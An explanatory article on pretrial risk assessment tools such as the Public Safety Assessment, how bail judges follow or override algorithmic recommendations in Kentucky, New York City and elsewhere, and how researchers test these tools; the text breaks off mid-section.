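# How judges use algorithmic recommendations, and how court decision tools are tested

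## Risk scores, recommendations and the judge's decision

Pretrial risk assessment tools use statistics to estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Many courts in the United States give these estimates to judges at bail hearings, often with a recommendation on how closely to supervise the person. Since 2024, some courts have also given judges AI assistants that research the law and draft text. The judge still makes the decision with both kinds of tool, so a tool can change what happens to a defendant only if it changes what the judge does.

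The best-studied American example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). A philanthropic foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build it, and they finished in 2013. By 2020, dozens of jurisdictions had adopted it, including three entire states, according to Greiner, Halen and colleagues' interim report on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020).

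### The hearing and the data

Bail hearings are short. In Dane County, a first appearance typically lasted three to seven minutes. A court commissioner (the judicial officer who handles first appearances there) saw 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, in a courtroom attached to the jail. The prosecutor discussed the charge and the criminal record. The public defender pointed out anything favourable in the charge or record and described the person's home, family and work. The arrested person was in the room but ordinarily did not address the court.

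Before the hearing, staff called assessors had looked up each person on the jail's morning list in court and police databases. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, lists the nine facts the PSA needs: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, any earlier misdemeanor conviction, any earlier felony conviction, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. The PSA does not use race or gender. Under the initiative's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), assessors may use only adult records and may not use anything the person tells them. Having a job or a sick parent therefore never affects the score, though the judge may well hear about both.

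The developers picked these nine factors using a large set of records. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) reports 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. A later local study, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, says about 750,000 cases were used to build the tool.

### From nine facts to two scores and a flag

The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper, but the rules for the PSA require software to avoid mistakes. Each factor carries points, and different factors count towards different outcomes. In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 22-year-old man for theft. He has one misdemeanor conviction and one felony conviction, both nonviolent, and neither led to a jail or prison sentence. He also has an open charge from last spring and has never missed a court date.

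Under the *PSA Scoring Grids* published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, he gets two points towards failure to appear: one for the pending charge and one for having a prior conviction. He gets seven towards a new arrest: two for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the misdemeanor and one for the felony. The pending charge, of which he has not yet been convicted, adds more to the new-arrest total than any other item.

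The PSA then converts each total to a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. Suppose our man scores 3 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest. A separate set of points, mostly for violent charges and convictions, determines whether a person is flagged for new violent arrest, and our man is not. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), the report to the court must show the three results separately, since a person may be quite likely to forget a hearing and very unlikely to hurt anyone.

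### From scores to a recommendation

A risk score is an estimate about a defendant's future and does not specify what the court should do with him. A policy rule converts scores into a recommendation, which is the action a tool proposes to the judge. For the PSA, local officials write that rule. Dane County called its version the Decision Making Framework (DMF); the newer name is a Release Conditions Matrix. The core of the rule is a grid, with the failure-to-appear score down one side, the new-arrest score along the other, and a level of supervision in each cell.

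The scoring is the same everywhere, but the grids differ by jurisdiction. The table compares the Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) with the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* for people with a failure-to-appear score of 3.

| New-arrest score | Montana | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Level 2: check in at least once a month | Level III: one meeting and one phone call a month |
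| 5 (our defendant) | Level 2: check in at least once a month | Level IV: two meetings and two phone calls a month |
| 6 | Level 3: check in at least twice a month | Level V: detention hearing |

So the same man, with the same record and scores, would by default get a monthly check-in in a Montana county and intensive supervision in New Orleans. One more point on the arrest scale would mean a second monthly check-in in Montana, but in New Orleans it would mean a hearing on whether to keep him in jail. A violence flag would also mean a hearing in New Orleans, because the city's rule moves anyone with a flag up one level.

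A local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and pretrial staff fills in the cells of the release conditions matrix, so the two places can differ without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells these teams to weigh state law, local policy and how many supervision staff they can afford. The guide also notes that someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many places add an instruction to consider stricter terms for certain charges. Montana, for instance, puts anyone charged with assaulting a partner or family member on at least Level 2.

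Advice on what belongs in a grid has changed. In *Best Practices in Pretrial*, a 2021 presentation for Dane County, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research told officials to replace the DMF, remove recommendations for detention or money bail, and stop raising levels automatically because of the charge. By that standard, the table should not include its bottom right cell.

The same PSA score does not stand for the same likelihood everywhere. A court that has just adopted the tool has no local figures. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, states on its grid that it borrows success rates from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA. Montana has its own figures, from cases that closed between 2023 and 2025. There, 49 percent of people with a 6, the worst failure-to-appear score, avoided a warrant for missing court. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release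 Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts that figure at 65 percent. A judge who reads a 6 as "will probably not turn up" would be right about half the time in Montana but, by Calaveras's figures, wrong more often than not.

### The decision, and what follows it

The commissioner in Dane County chose mainly between a signature bond and a cash bond. A person given a signature bond went home without paying and owed money only if they broke the terms, while a person given a cash bond had to deposit the money before release. Officials considered Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bond too burdensome to use, so a commissioner who wanted something stricter than near-automatic release set a cash bond, knowing that a high one might well keep the person in jail until the case ended.

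The one-page recommendation was only part of what the commissioner considered. State law required the commissioner to weigh the gravity of the charge, the possible penalty, the person's record and any earlier breach of bail. The law allowed a money condition only in the amount needed to ensure the person appeared in court. Researchers call it an override when a judge departs from the recommendation, whether to be more lenient or more severe.

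While our defendant waits for trial, he may get text messages about his hearings. If he misses one without excuse and the court issues a warrant, that counts as a failure to appear. If police arrest or cite him for an offense that can carry jail time, that counts as a new arrest. Most studies evaluate these tools on pretrial misconduct, which includes both outcomes. If he comes before a bail court again within two years of a missed hearing, the tool will add two points to his failure-to-appear total and one to his new-arrest total.

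If a judge sets a bond that a defendant cannot pay, nobody will learn whether the defendant would have come to court. Researchers can observe behaviour on release only for people whom a judge released. This is the selective labels problem, and it complicates almost every attempt to compare judges with algorithms.

### Two ways of being wrong

A bail decision can be wrong by restricting someone who would have caused no harm if released (a false positive) or by unconditionally releasing someone who then causes harm (a false negative). The public hears about false negatives because there is a crime to report and a person to name. False positives leave no such evidence. The person sits in jail or reports to an officer every week, and no harm occurs, but none would have occurred without the restriction either.

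Every tool leaves some risk of detaining people who would not be arrested again or releasing people who would. In Montana, the share of people with a new arrest rises with the risk score. It is 10 percent at score 1, then 18, 25, 38, 43 and 54 percent at scores 2 through 6. Detaining everyone with a score of 6 would therefore detain the 46 in every 100 who have no new arrest, while releasing them all would release the 54 who do.

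Where to draw the line depends on how bad each error is. Say a court regards one new arrest as *w* times as bad as one needless restriction, and suppose, generously, that the restriction always prevents the arrest. Restricting a group whose chance of arrest is *p* then does more good than harm when *p* × *w* is larger than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/(1 + *w*). If the two errors weigh the same, the line is at 50 percent and only the 6s face restriction. If an arrest is four times as bad, the line drops to 20 percent and everyone from score 3 upwards does. If a needless restriction is twice as bad as an arrest, the line is at 67 percent and nobody does. (The real calculation is messier, because Montana's rates come from people who were on release, many of them under supervision.)

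All three policies use the same data, and better statistics would not determine which one to adopt. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in their research review *Man and Machine*, call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. They interpret part of the disagreement among judges the same way. A strict judge and a lenient one may agree about the risk but differ over which error they would rather make.

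Errors can also fall unevenly across groups. *PSA Research*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, summarises a study of Lucas County, Ohio, that found false positives were more common among Black people than among others, and false negatives more common among women than among men. When groups have different underlying rates of rearrest, it is mathematically impossible for both a tool's error rates and the meaning of its predictions to be the same in every group. Deciding which kind of equality matters more is again a question of values.

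### The tool advises and the judge decides

American law leaves such questions to the judge, at least formally. The leading case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), concerned sentencing rather than bail and involved a different tool, COMPAS. This commercial product rates people from 1 to 10, and its maker treats how it weights its factors as a trade secret.

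Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and the sentencing judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the ratings violated due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, he was entitled to a sentence based on him as an individual rather than on a statistical group, and the tool took gender into account.

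The court ruled against Loomis, holding that a judge may consider the score if it is not the determinative factor and if other, independent factors support the sentence. It also required every report containing a COMPAS score to carry warnings that the method is proprietary, that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, that some studies raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as riskier, and that such tools need constant re-checking. The court expected judges to set aside a score that did not fit the defendant, and noted that the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases. Justice Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges to put their reasoning about the tool on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

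*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, but its position is the usual one and also holds for the PSA. Greiner and colleagues state explicitly that the PSA itself makes no recommendation and that the DMF's recommendation does not bind the judge. Montana's matrix also leaves the judge free to deviate from it.

The word "determinative" is the weak point, because nobody can check in a single case whether the score changed the sentence. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. That may be true, but the judge himself may not know. Researchers can check whether scores affect decisions over many cases by comparing the decisions judges make with the score to those they make without it.

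### Three questions, and how to answer the last one

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that public argument tends to run together.

Researchers usually measure how well a tool predicts with a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to miss court, for example, had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. In Fulton County, Georgia, the PSA's AUC was 0.62 to 0.65.

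Even a modestly accurate tool might predict better than a tired commissioner with five minutes per case, but it might also predict worse, since the judge sees things the data leave out. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's formal account, the tool uses recorded facts, *X*. The judge also has *X*, plus unrecorded facts about the case, *U*, but is influenced by noise, *ε*, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own fatigue. Whether the judge predicts better than the tool depends on whether *U* improves the judge's predictions more than *ε* worsens them, and on how consistently the judge uses *X*.

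*Do judges decide better when they have the tool?* This is the question that matters for a court deciding whether to buy or keep one. Good answers to the other two questions do not settle it, because judges may ignore an accurate score or follow it in the cases where it is wrong. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the summary of their final report, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the PSA modestly changed commissioners' decisions in Dane County but did not change missed court dates or new arrests.

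Comparing a court before and after it adopts a tool can easily misstate the tool's effect if other things change too. Dane County changed its rules in July 2016 so that arrested people saw a commissioner sooner, and the median wait fell from 64.5 hours to 47.7. The county began using the PSA ten months later, at about the time it started offering text reminders of court dates. Anyone comparing jail time in 2015 and 2018 would have credited the PSA with some of the effect of the earlier hearings.

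A randomised trial avoids this by letting chance decide which cases, judges or courts get the tool. In Dane County, a process much like a coin flip determined whether the commissioner received the PSA printout in each case. Both groups of cases had the quicker hearings and the same access to text reminders. With enough cases, the two groups are alike in everything except the printout, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the printout.

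When no one has run a randomized trial, researchers can use a quasi-experiment, which relies on circumstances that divided cases in a nearly random way. Some quasi-experiments compare decisions before and after a rule change, with a similar court that did not change as a comparison. Others compare people just above and just below a cut-off, who are almost the same except that only one side gets the stricter recommendation. Others use the random assignment of cases to judges in many courts, which sends similar defendants to lenient and severe judges by chance. Quasi-experiments can draw on years of records from many places at little cost. However, they depend on an assumption, for example that nothing else changed at the cut-off, which the researcher has to defend and can seldom prove.

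### Scores and text

The tools discussed so far score people. A generative AI assistant instead uses a large language model to answer a judge's questions, summarise a file or draft part of a ruling. Courts have begun to use such assistants, which raise the same worry that judges will rely on them too much or too little. But the PSA always gives the same scores for the same nine facts, and courts know within months or a year or two whether a released person came to court. No comparable event later shows whether a draft ruling was right or wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave these assistants out of their review and note that the legal correctness of an opinion is inherently hard to measure. Anyone testing an assistant must first define what counts as a better decision.

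## When and why judges follow a recommendation

When a court adopts a tool like the PSA, judges usually start seeing risk scores and recommendations on the same day, so it is hard to tell which one caused any change in their decisions. In Kentucky, judges had risk scores for years before the state added recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this gap to measure the effect of the recommendations alone.

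### Kentucky adds advice to a score

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer called a judge, described the defendant and the alleged incident, and got a decision in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had yet reviewed the charge.

The officer could also pass on a risk level from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. Judges heard only the level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. Our 22-year-old theft defendant would have been a moderate risk with 10 points: seven for his open charge, two for the misdemeanor conviction and one for the felony. If officers had failed to verify his address and means of support, he would have had 13 points and still been a moderate risk. Being on probation for the felony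 would then have added one more point and made him high risk.

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011. To reduce the number of people behind bars, the legislature recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist and its points stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk."

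The recommendations were much more lenient than judges' existing practice. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a legislature satisfied with existing practice would have recommended leniency for scores below 4, but the actual legislature recommended it for scores below 14.

### Two theories of why advice matters

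Under the prediction theory, a recommendation matters only because it gives the judge information about the defendant's risk, while under the liability theory it matters because it changes how much blame the judge takes for a mistake. If a judge releases someone against advice, or with no advice, and that person commits a crime, the judge takes the blame, whereas a judge who followed the advice can blame whoever wrote it.

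Albright sets this out in a small model. Let *p*ₘ be the chance of pretrial misconduct under lenient bail and *C*ₘ the blame the judge expects if it happens. Let *p*_d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail and *C*_d the cost to the judge of having detained someone. The model assumes that nobody blames a judge for misconduct by a person who posted money bail, since strictness then looks like the right call. The judge therefore sets money bail when

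*p*ₘ × *C*ₘ > *p*_d × *C*_d.

Suppose a judge puts our defendant's chance of misconduct at 30 percent and the chance that he cannot pay at 50 percent. Detaining him costs the judge 1 unit of criticism and a visible mistake costs 4. Leniency then has an expected cost of 1.2 and money bail a cost of 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. Now the legislature recommends leniency, and the blame for a mistake falls from 4 to 1.5. The expected cost of leniency drops to 0.45, and the judge lets him go. The judge still thinks there is a 30 percent chance of trouble. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

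The theories make different predictions about June 2011. Judges already had the risk levels, so a recommendation computed from those levels gave them no new information about a defendant. If the prediction theory fully explains the effect of recommendations, bail decisions should not have changed. If the liability theory is right, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

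### Comparing changes over time

Albright's first method, differences-in-differences, takes the change in the lenient bail rate for low- and moderate-risk cases, which got the new advice, and subtracts the change for high-risk cases, which did not. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone that summer, such as overcrowded jails, would raise both rates and cancel out.

Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the cases with advice than in those without. (In an appendix with slightly more cases, the estimate is 16 to 17 points.) The rate in the cases with advice had been 31 percent, so this is an increase of about half, the source of the 50 percent figure often cited from the study. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by 14.8 points from a base of 60 percent at a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from a base of 18 percent at a score of 13, a much larger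 relative increase.

This method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the advice. They did before the law, but Albright could use less than three months of data from that period because Kentucky had changed the checklist's points on March 18, 2011. The same law also had police issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. This would have changed the mix of people coming up for bail, so Albright dropped those offenses from the data.

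### Comparing people on either side of a line

The other method, differences-in-discontinuities, focuses on cases close to the cutoff between 13 and 14 points. After June 2011, judges received advice to be lenient only for people with 13 points or fewer. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail to people just below the cutoff than to people just above it.

The recommendation doesn't account for all of that jump. Judges also hear "moderate" for a score of 13 and "high" for a 14, and people who score 14 are more likely to have a felony conviction. Both were already true before the law, when judges received no recommendation, and the jump at the cutoff was then 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation itself. The base rate of leniency at the cutoff was 16 percent, so the recommendation increased leniency by about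 40 percent in marginal cases.

House Bill 463 also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had never asked for the level before, part of the 6.2 points could come from their learning that a defendant was moderate risk, rather than from the recommendation. Albright therefore looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Being labeled low instead of moderate raised a defendant's chance of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who had ignored the levels respond to them like other judges, then judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

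Up to a fifth of the label's effect may be included in the 6.2 points. At the upper line, the label explains at most the whole 6.5-point jump from before the law, so its effect is at most 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points. The effect of the advice is therefore between 4.6 points (6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1) and 6.2 points. On a base of 16 percent, that is the 30–40 percent rise that Albright reports for marginal cases.

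The 50 percent figure is the unadjusted rise among everyone with low or moderate risk, while the 30–40 percent figure is the adjusted rise among those near the cutoff. That range is also less certain than it looks, because it is calculated as if the 80 percent were exact, and the gap between 7.9 and 9.9 could be due to chance.

Albright also makes a simpler check, using the roughly 7 percent of cases that involved a misdemeanor and a score of 0. A score of 0 means the defendant had no criminal record and had a steady address and a means of support. A judge learns nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet the share of these defendants given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that advice can change decisions without adding information.

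### Which version reports what

Albright's estimate of the rise for marginal cases has changed between drafts, from 50 percent in March 2024 to 40 percent in November 2024 and 30–40 percent in April 2025. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, still uses the 50 percent figure for people just below the cut-off.

The March 2024 version also reported that the advice widened the gap between Black and white defendants. Black defendants gained less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the advice. The gap therefore arose largely from differences between judges. Albright suggested that advice may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. The April 2025 version does not contain this analysis, so the finding is best treated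 as provisional and cited to the earlier draft.

### Is it really about blame?

Albright's results count against the prediction theory. They do not prove the liability theory, and Albright claims only that they are consistent with it. In McKay's article, Albright says that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". But the advice could have worked in at least three other ways.

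Judges may have followed the recommendation out of duty, because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. They may have found it easier to accept a default than to give a reason for departing from it, even a two-word one. They may also have learned something from the recommendation. The label "moderate" shows that a defendant is riskier than a "low" one, but not how risky he is. A judge who hears that the state considers moderate-risk people safe enough to release could reasonably lower an estimate that had been too high. The defendants with no record make this last explanation less likely, but duty and convenience could explain those cases as well as blame could.

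If judges followed the recommendation because they were obeying the legislature, the same advice from a software company might affect their decisions much less. If they wanted protection from blame, a company's advice could also influence them, as long as the public would accept it as an excuse.

Albright collects some anecdotal evidence from other places. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after his office set low bail for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist told a reporter how hard it would be to let someone go after a program had rated that person high risk. These anecdotes show that people in such jobs know how it would look if they ignored a warning.

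Albright cites two further studies in which advice changed decisions, but neither can establish why. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines, an older form of advice to judges, and found that when someone had added up the numbers wrongly, sentences moved in the direction of the mistake. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

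Even in Kentucky, most judges usually declined to follow the state's recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The median judge released only 37 percent of them this way, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

### Just before an election

If blame matters, judges should behave differently when blame is more dangerous to them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections and used a tool that recommended either release or detention. For each quarter, the paper compares judges who were up for re-election with colleagues who were not.

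Judges facing an election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that scrutiny from voters does not make judges use the tool more effectively.

The appendix by Angelova and colleagues covers 38,953 bail hearings held between November 2016 and July 2019 before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The comparison between those 17 and the other judges looks fair because both groups saw almost the same kinds of defendants. In both, 43 percent of defendants faced a felony charge, and the tool recommended detaining 20 percent. Over the whole period, the judges released 88 percent of the people the tool recommended releasing and 67 percent of those it recommended detaining, so they had plenty of room to become stricter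 when they were up for re-election.

This fits the liability theory well. Releasing someone the tool recommended detaining is about the most politically risky thing a bail judge can do, because if that person commits a crime, an opponent can cite both the crime and the ignored warning. But the recommendation may have had little effect. Defendants with high scores tend to have long records, and a judge who is nervous about an election might detain more of them without looking at the recommendation. Separating the two explanations would require high-risk defendants who came with no recommendation, but judges in this court received one in every case. The sample is also small, with 17 judges and a single election year.

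### Release advice in New York City

In New York City, staff of the Criminal Justice Agency interview people before their first hearing and score them from 0 to 25. Unlike on the PSA, a high score is good, because it means the person is likely to come to court. The judge, prosecutor and defense then receive one of three recommendations: release on recognizance (no bail and no supervision), consider all options, or do not release on recognizance.

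A 2025 Data Collaborative for Justice report by Goh, Rempel and Weill, *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared this advice with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88 percent of people, and judges granted it to 63 percent. How often the decision matched the advice depended heavily on the charge.

| Charge | Decision matched advice to release | Decision matched advice against release |
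|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges nearly always followed strict recommendations but often departed from lenient ones. When the tool recommended releasing someone charged with a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention in 41 percent of cases and chose supervised release in 29 percent. They granted release on recognizance in 11 percent of cases involving gun and other weapons charges, compared with 48 percent of assault cases.

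Among people charged with violent felonies, judges released on recognizance only 39 percent of those with a perfect score of 25. Goh and colleagues note that, in a separate check of the tool, 96 percent of people with that score came to every court date. They conclude that judges give too much weight to the charge, past convictions and unstable housing, even though the score already includes the last two.

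That conclusion calls for some caution because the 96 percent comes only from people whom judges had released, so the selective labels problem applies. If judges detained the people who seemed least reliable for reasons not captured in the tool's data, the people they released would have a good record of coming to court. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since people charged with violent felonies and then released come to court more reliably than others.

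The judges may also have feared being blamed if someone they released shot a person, which is more likely to make the news than a missed hearing. New York law does not let them set bail on the grounds that a person is dangerous. The tool predicts only whether the person will return to court, so its recommendation would give judges very little protection from that blame. This fear would explain the 11 percent for weapons charges, but so would a 2022 amendment that requires judges to consider a person's history with firearms.

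In violent felony cases, judges followed recommendations for release less often for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white defendants. The tool recommended release on recognizance for almost the same share of Black, Hispanic and white defendants (78, 78 and 77 percent). When it did, judges released 26 percent of Black, 32 percent of Hispanic and 43 percent of white defendants on recognizance. About half of the 17-point difference between Black and white defendants remained after Goh and colleagues accounted for charges, criminal history, housing and other recorded facts.

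How often judges followed a release recommendation also varied by borough. When the tool recommended release for people charged with nonviolent felonies, judges released them 72 percent of the time in the Bronx and 39 to 43 percent of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people against the tool's advice, so they were more lenient in general rather than especially deferential to the tool, which usually recommended leniency for most charges.

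Goh and colleagues can show how often decisions matched the advice, but not whether a judge read it. Every agreement rate has this limitation. A judge who never looked at the tool, but released nearly everyone charged with a misdemeanor, would appear to follow it closely in those cases if it usually recommended release. The Kentucky study avoids this problem by measuring whether decisions changed when the advice did.

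### Why adherence rates differ between courts

Judges in New York's felony cases mostly resisted advice to release, while those in the election study mostly resisted advice to detain. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a court where judges also resisted advice to detain more often, overriding 54 percent of those recommendations and 12 percent of recommendations to release.

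Part of this contrast comes from definitions. Angelova and colleagues count people as released if they left jail at any point before their case ended. Goh and colleagues count a decision as a match only if the judge released the person without conditions, so supervised release counts as a departure. The tools also have different thresholds. New York's recommends against release on recognizance for only 9 percent of people, while the tool in the election study recommends detaining 20 percent. Judges will reject more recommendations to detain if a tool recommends detaining more people than they would. Adherence rates from two courts are therefore weak evidence of which judges trust their tool more.

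Judges within the same system also differ in how often they follow recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* finds that 15 percent of judges follow release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent follow them more than 70 percent of the time. As in New York, judges who depart from the recommendations often do so because they penalize criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool does.

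### What judges say about it

Some judges talk openly about protecting themselves from blame. In New York, according to a news report that Albright quotes, judges "routinely stated" in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. They meant the state's bail reform, which binds them, unlike a recommendation they could ignore, but they evidently wanted people in court to know whose decision it was. The sociologist Sino Esthappan has studied what judges say about risk scores, and Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a news article, describes judges talking about how far they trust the scores and about protecting their reputations.

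For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing. Most of the judges ignored it and called it useless and boring. Pruss attributes this to three things rather than a fear of algorithms: counties had their own habits about the reports judges read before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool after years of opposition, and judges were poorly informed about it.

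Interviews are limited here because few judges would tell a researcher that they jailed someone to protect their own career. So when a judge brings up reputation unprompted, that is fairly good evidence that it matters. A judge's claim that the score made no difference, like the one in *Loomis*, is weak evidence that it didn't.

### Experiments with members of the public

Before most of this court evidence existed, researchers tested advice on volunteers. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to estimate the risk posed by defendants described in short profiles, and showed some participants a tool's score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the tool alone, and they could not tell how accurate the tool was. Seeing the score also tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.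 *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), by Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi, reported an experiment in which a tool's advice had only a small effect on lay people's predictions. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended did not make them follow the advice more.

In these experiments, researchers randomly choose who sees the score, have many people judge the same case, and know how each case turned out. This makes the experiments a good way to learn how people combine a number with a description, and to find mistakes that a court should then look for among its own judges.

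Experiments with volunteers are a poor guide to how often judges will follow advice. The volunteers had never run a bail hearing and had little knowledge of their own, so they might rely on the tool more than a judge would. They also had little to lose: Albright's *C*ₘ was close to zero for them, because no newspaper would name them if the defendant committed a crime. An experiment like this can test the prediction theory, but it leaves out the personal risk on which the liability theory depends. The small effect of advice on volunteers is therefore compatible with the large effect in Kentucky.

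Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2019) gave judges a hypothetical sentencing case, with or without a risk assessment, and varied whether the defendant was rich or poor. The assessment made judges less likely to jail the richer defendant and more likely to jail the poorer one. The judges had the training and habits of the job, but the defendant was imaginary, so nobody could blame them for what he did next.

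## Whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

Courts let judges override a tool because a judge may know something about the defendant that the tool does not use. Overrides only help if judges use that knowledge well, and an early study of New York City bail cases gave reason to doubt that they do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine learning model on past cases and compared its choices with the judges'. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime.

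Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that would replace them. But a court that adopts a tool like the PSA keeps the judge, and the two together might do better than either alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by comparing judges who had a tool with the same tool by itself. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main findings.

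### The cases nobody can observe

The selective labels problem makes it hard to compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's. Suppose a judge sees eight defendants, labeled A to H from lowest risk score to highest, and releases six. An algorithm that also had to release six would choose the defendants with the lowest scores, A to F.

| Defendant | Judge's decision | What a researcher can see | What would happen on release |
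|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | No misconduct | No misconduct |
| B | Release | No misconduct | No misconduct |
| C | Detain | Nothing | Misconduct |
| D | Release | No misconduct | No misconduct |
| E | Release | Misconduct | Misconduct |
| F | Detain | Nothing | Misconduct |
| G | Release | Misconduct | Misconduct |
| H | Release | No misconduct | No misconduct |

Two of the judge's six releases ended in misconduct, a rate of 33 percent. Three of the algorithm's six picks would have done so, a rate of 50 percent. But a researcher has outcomes only for the four picks the judge also released (A, B, D and E). One of those four ended in misconduct, which gives the algorithm a rate of 25 percent and makes it seem better than the judge. The judge detained the other two, C and F, because she had noticed something the score missed, and both would have committed misconduct if released.

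Angelova and colleagues write this error as an equation. The gap a researcher sees is the true gap plus selection bias, which is the difference between the algorithm's true rate and its rate among people the judge happened to release:

33 − 25 = (33 − 50) + (50 − 25), or 8 = −17 + 25.

One cautious approach is to consider every possible outcome for C and F. If neither would have caused trouble, the algorithm's rate is 17 percent, and if both would have, it is 50 percent. The judge's 33 percent lies between the two, so this method can't show whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with real data, where the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

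### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. According to NBER's summary, judges there rejected advice to detain more often than advice to release. The tool gave each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants with a 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases.

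The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The report contained the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, and also information the tool did not use, such as a description of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. The judge then announced the decision to the defendant by video, in under five minutes and almost never with a prosecutor present.

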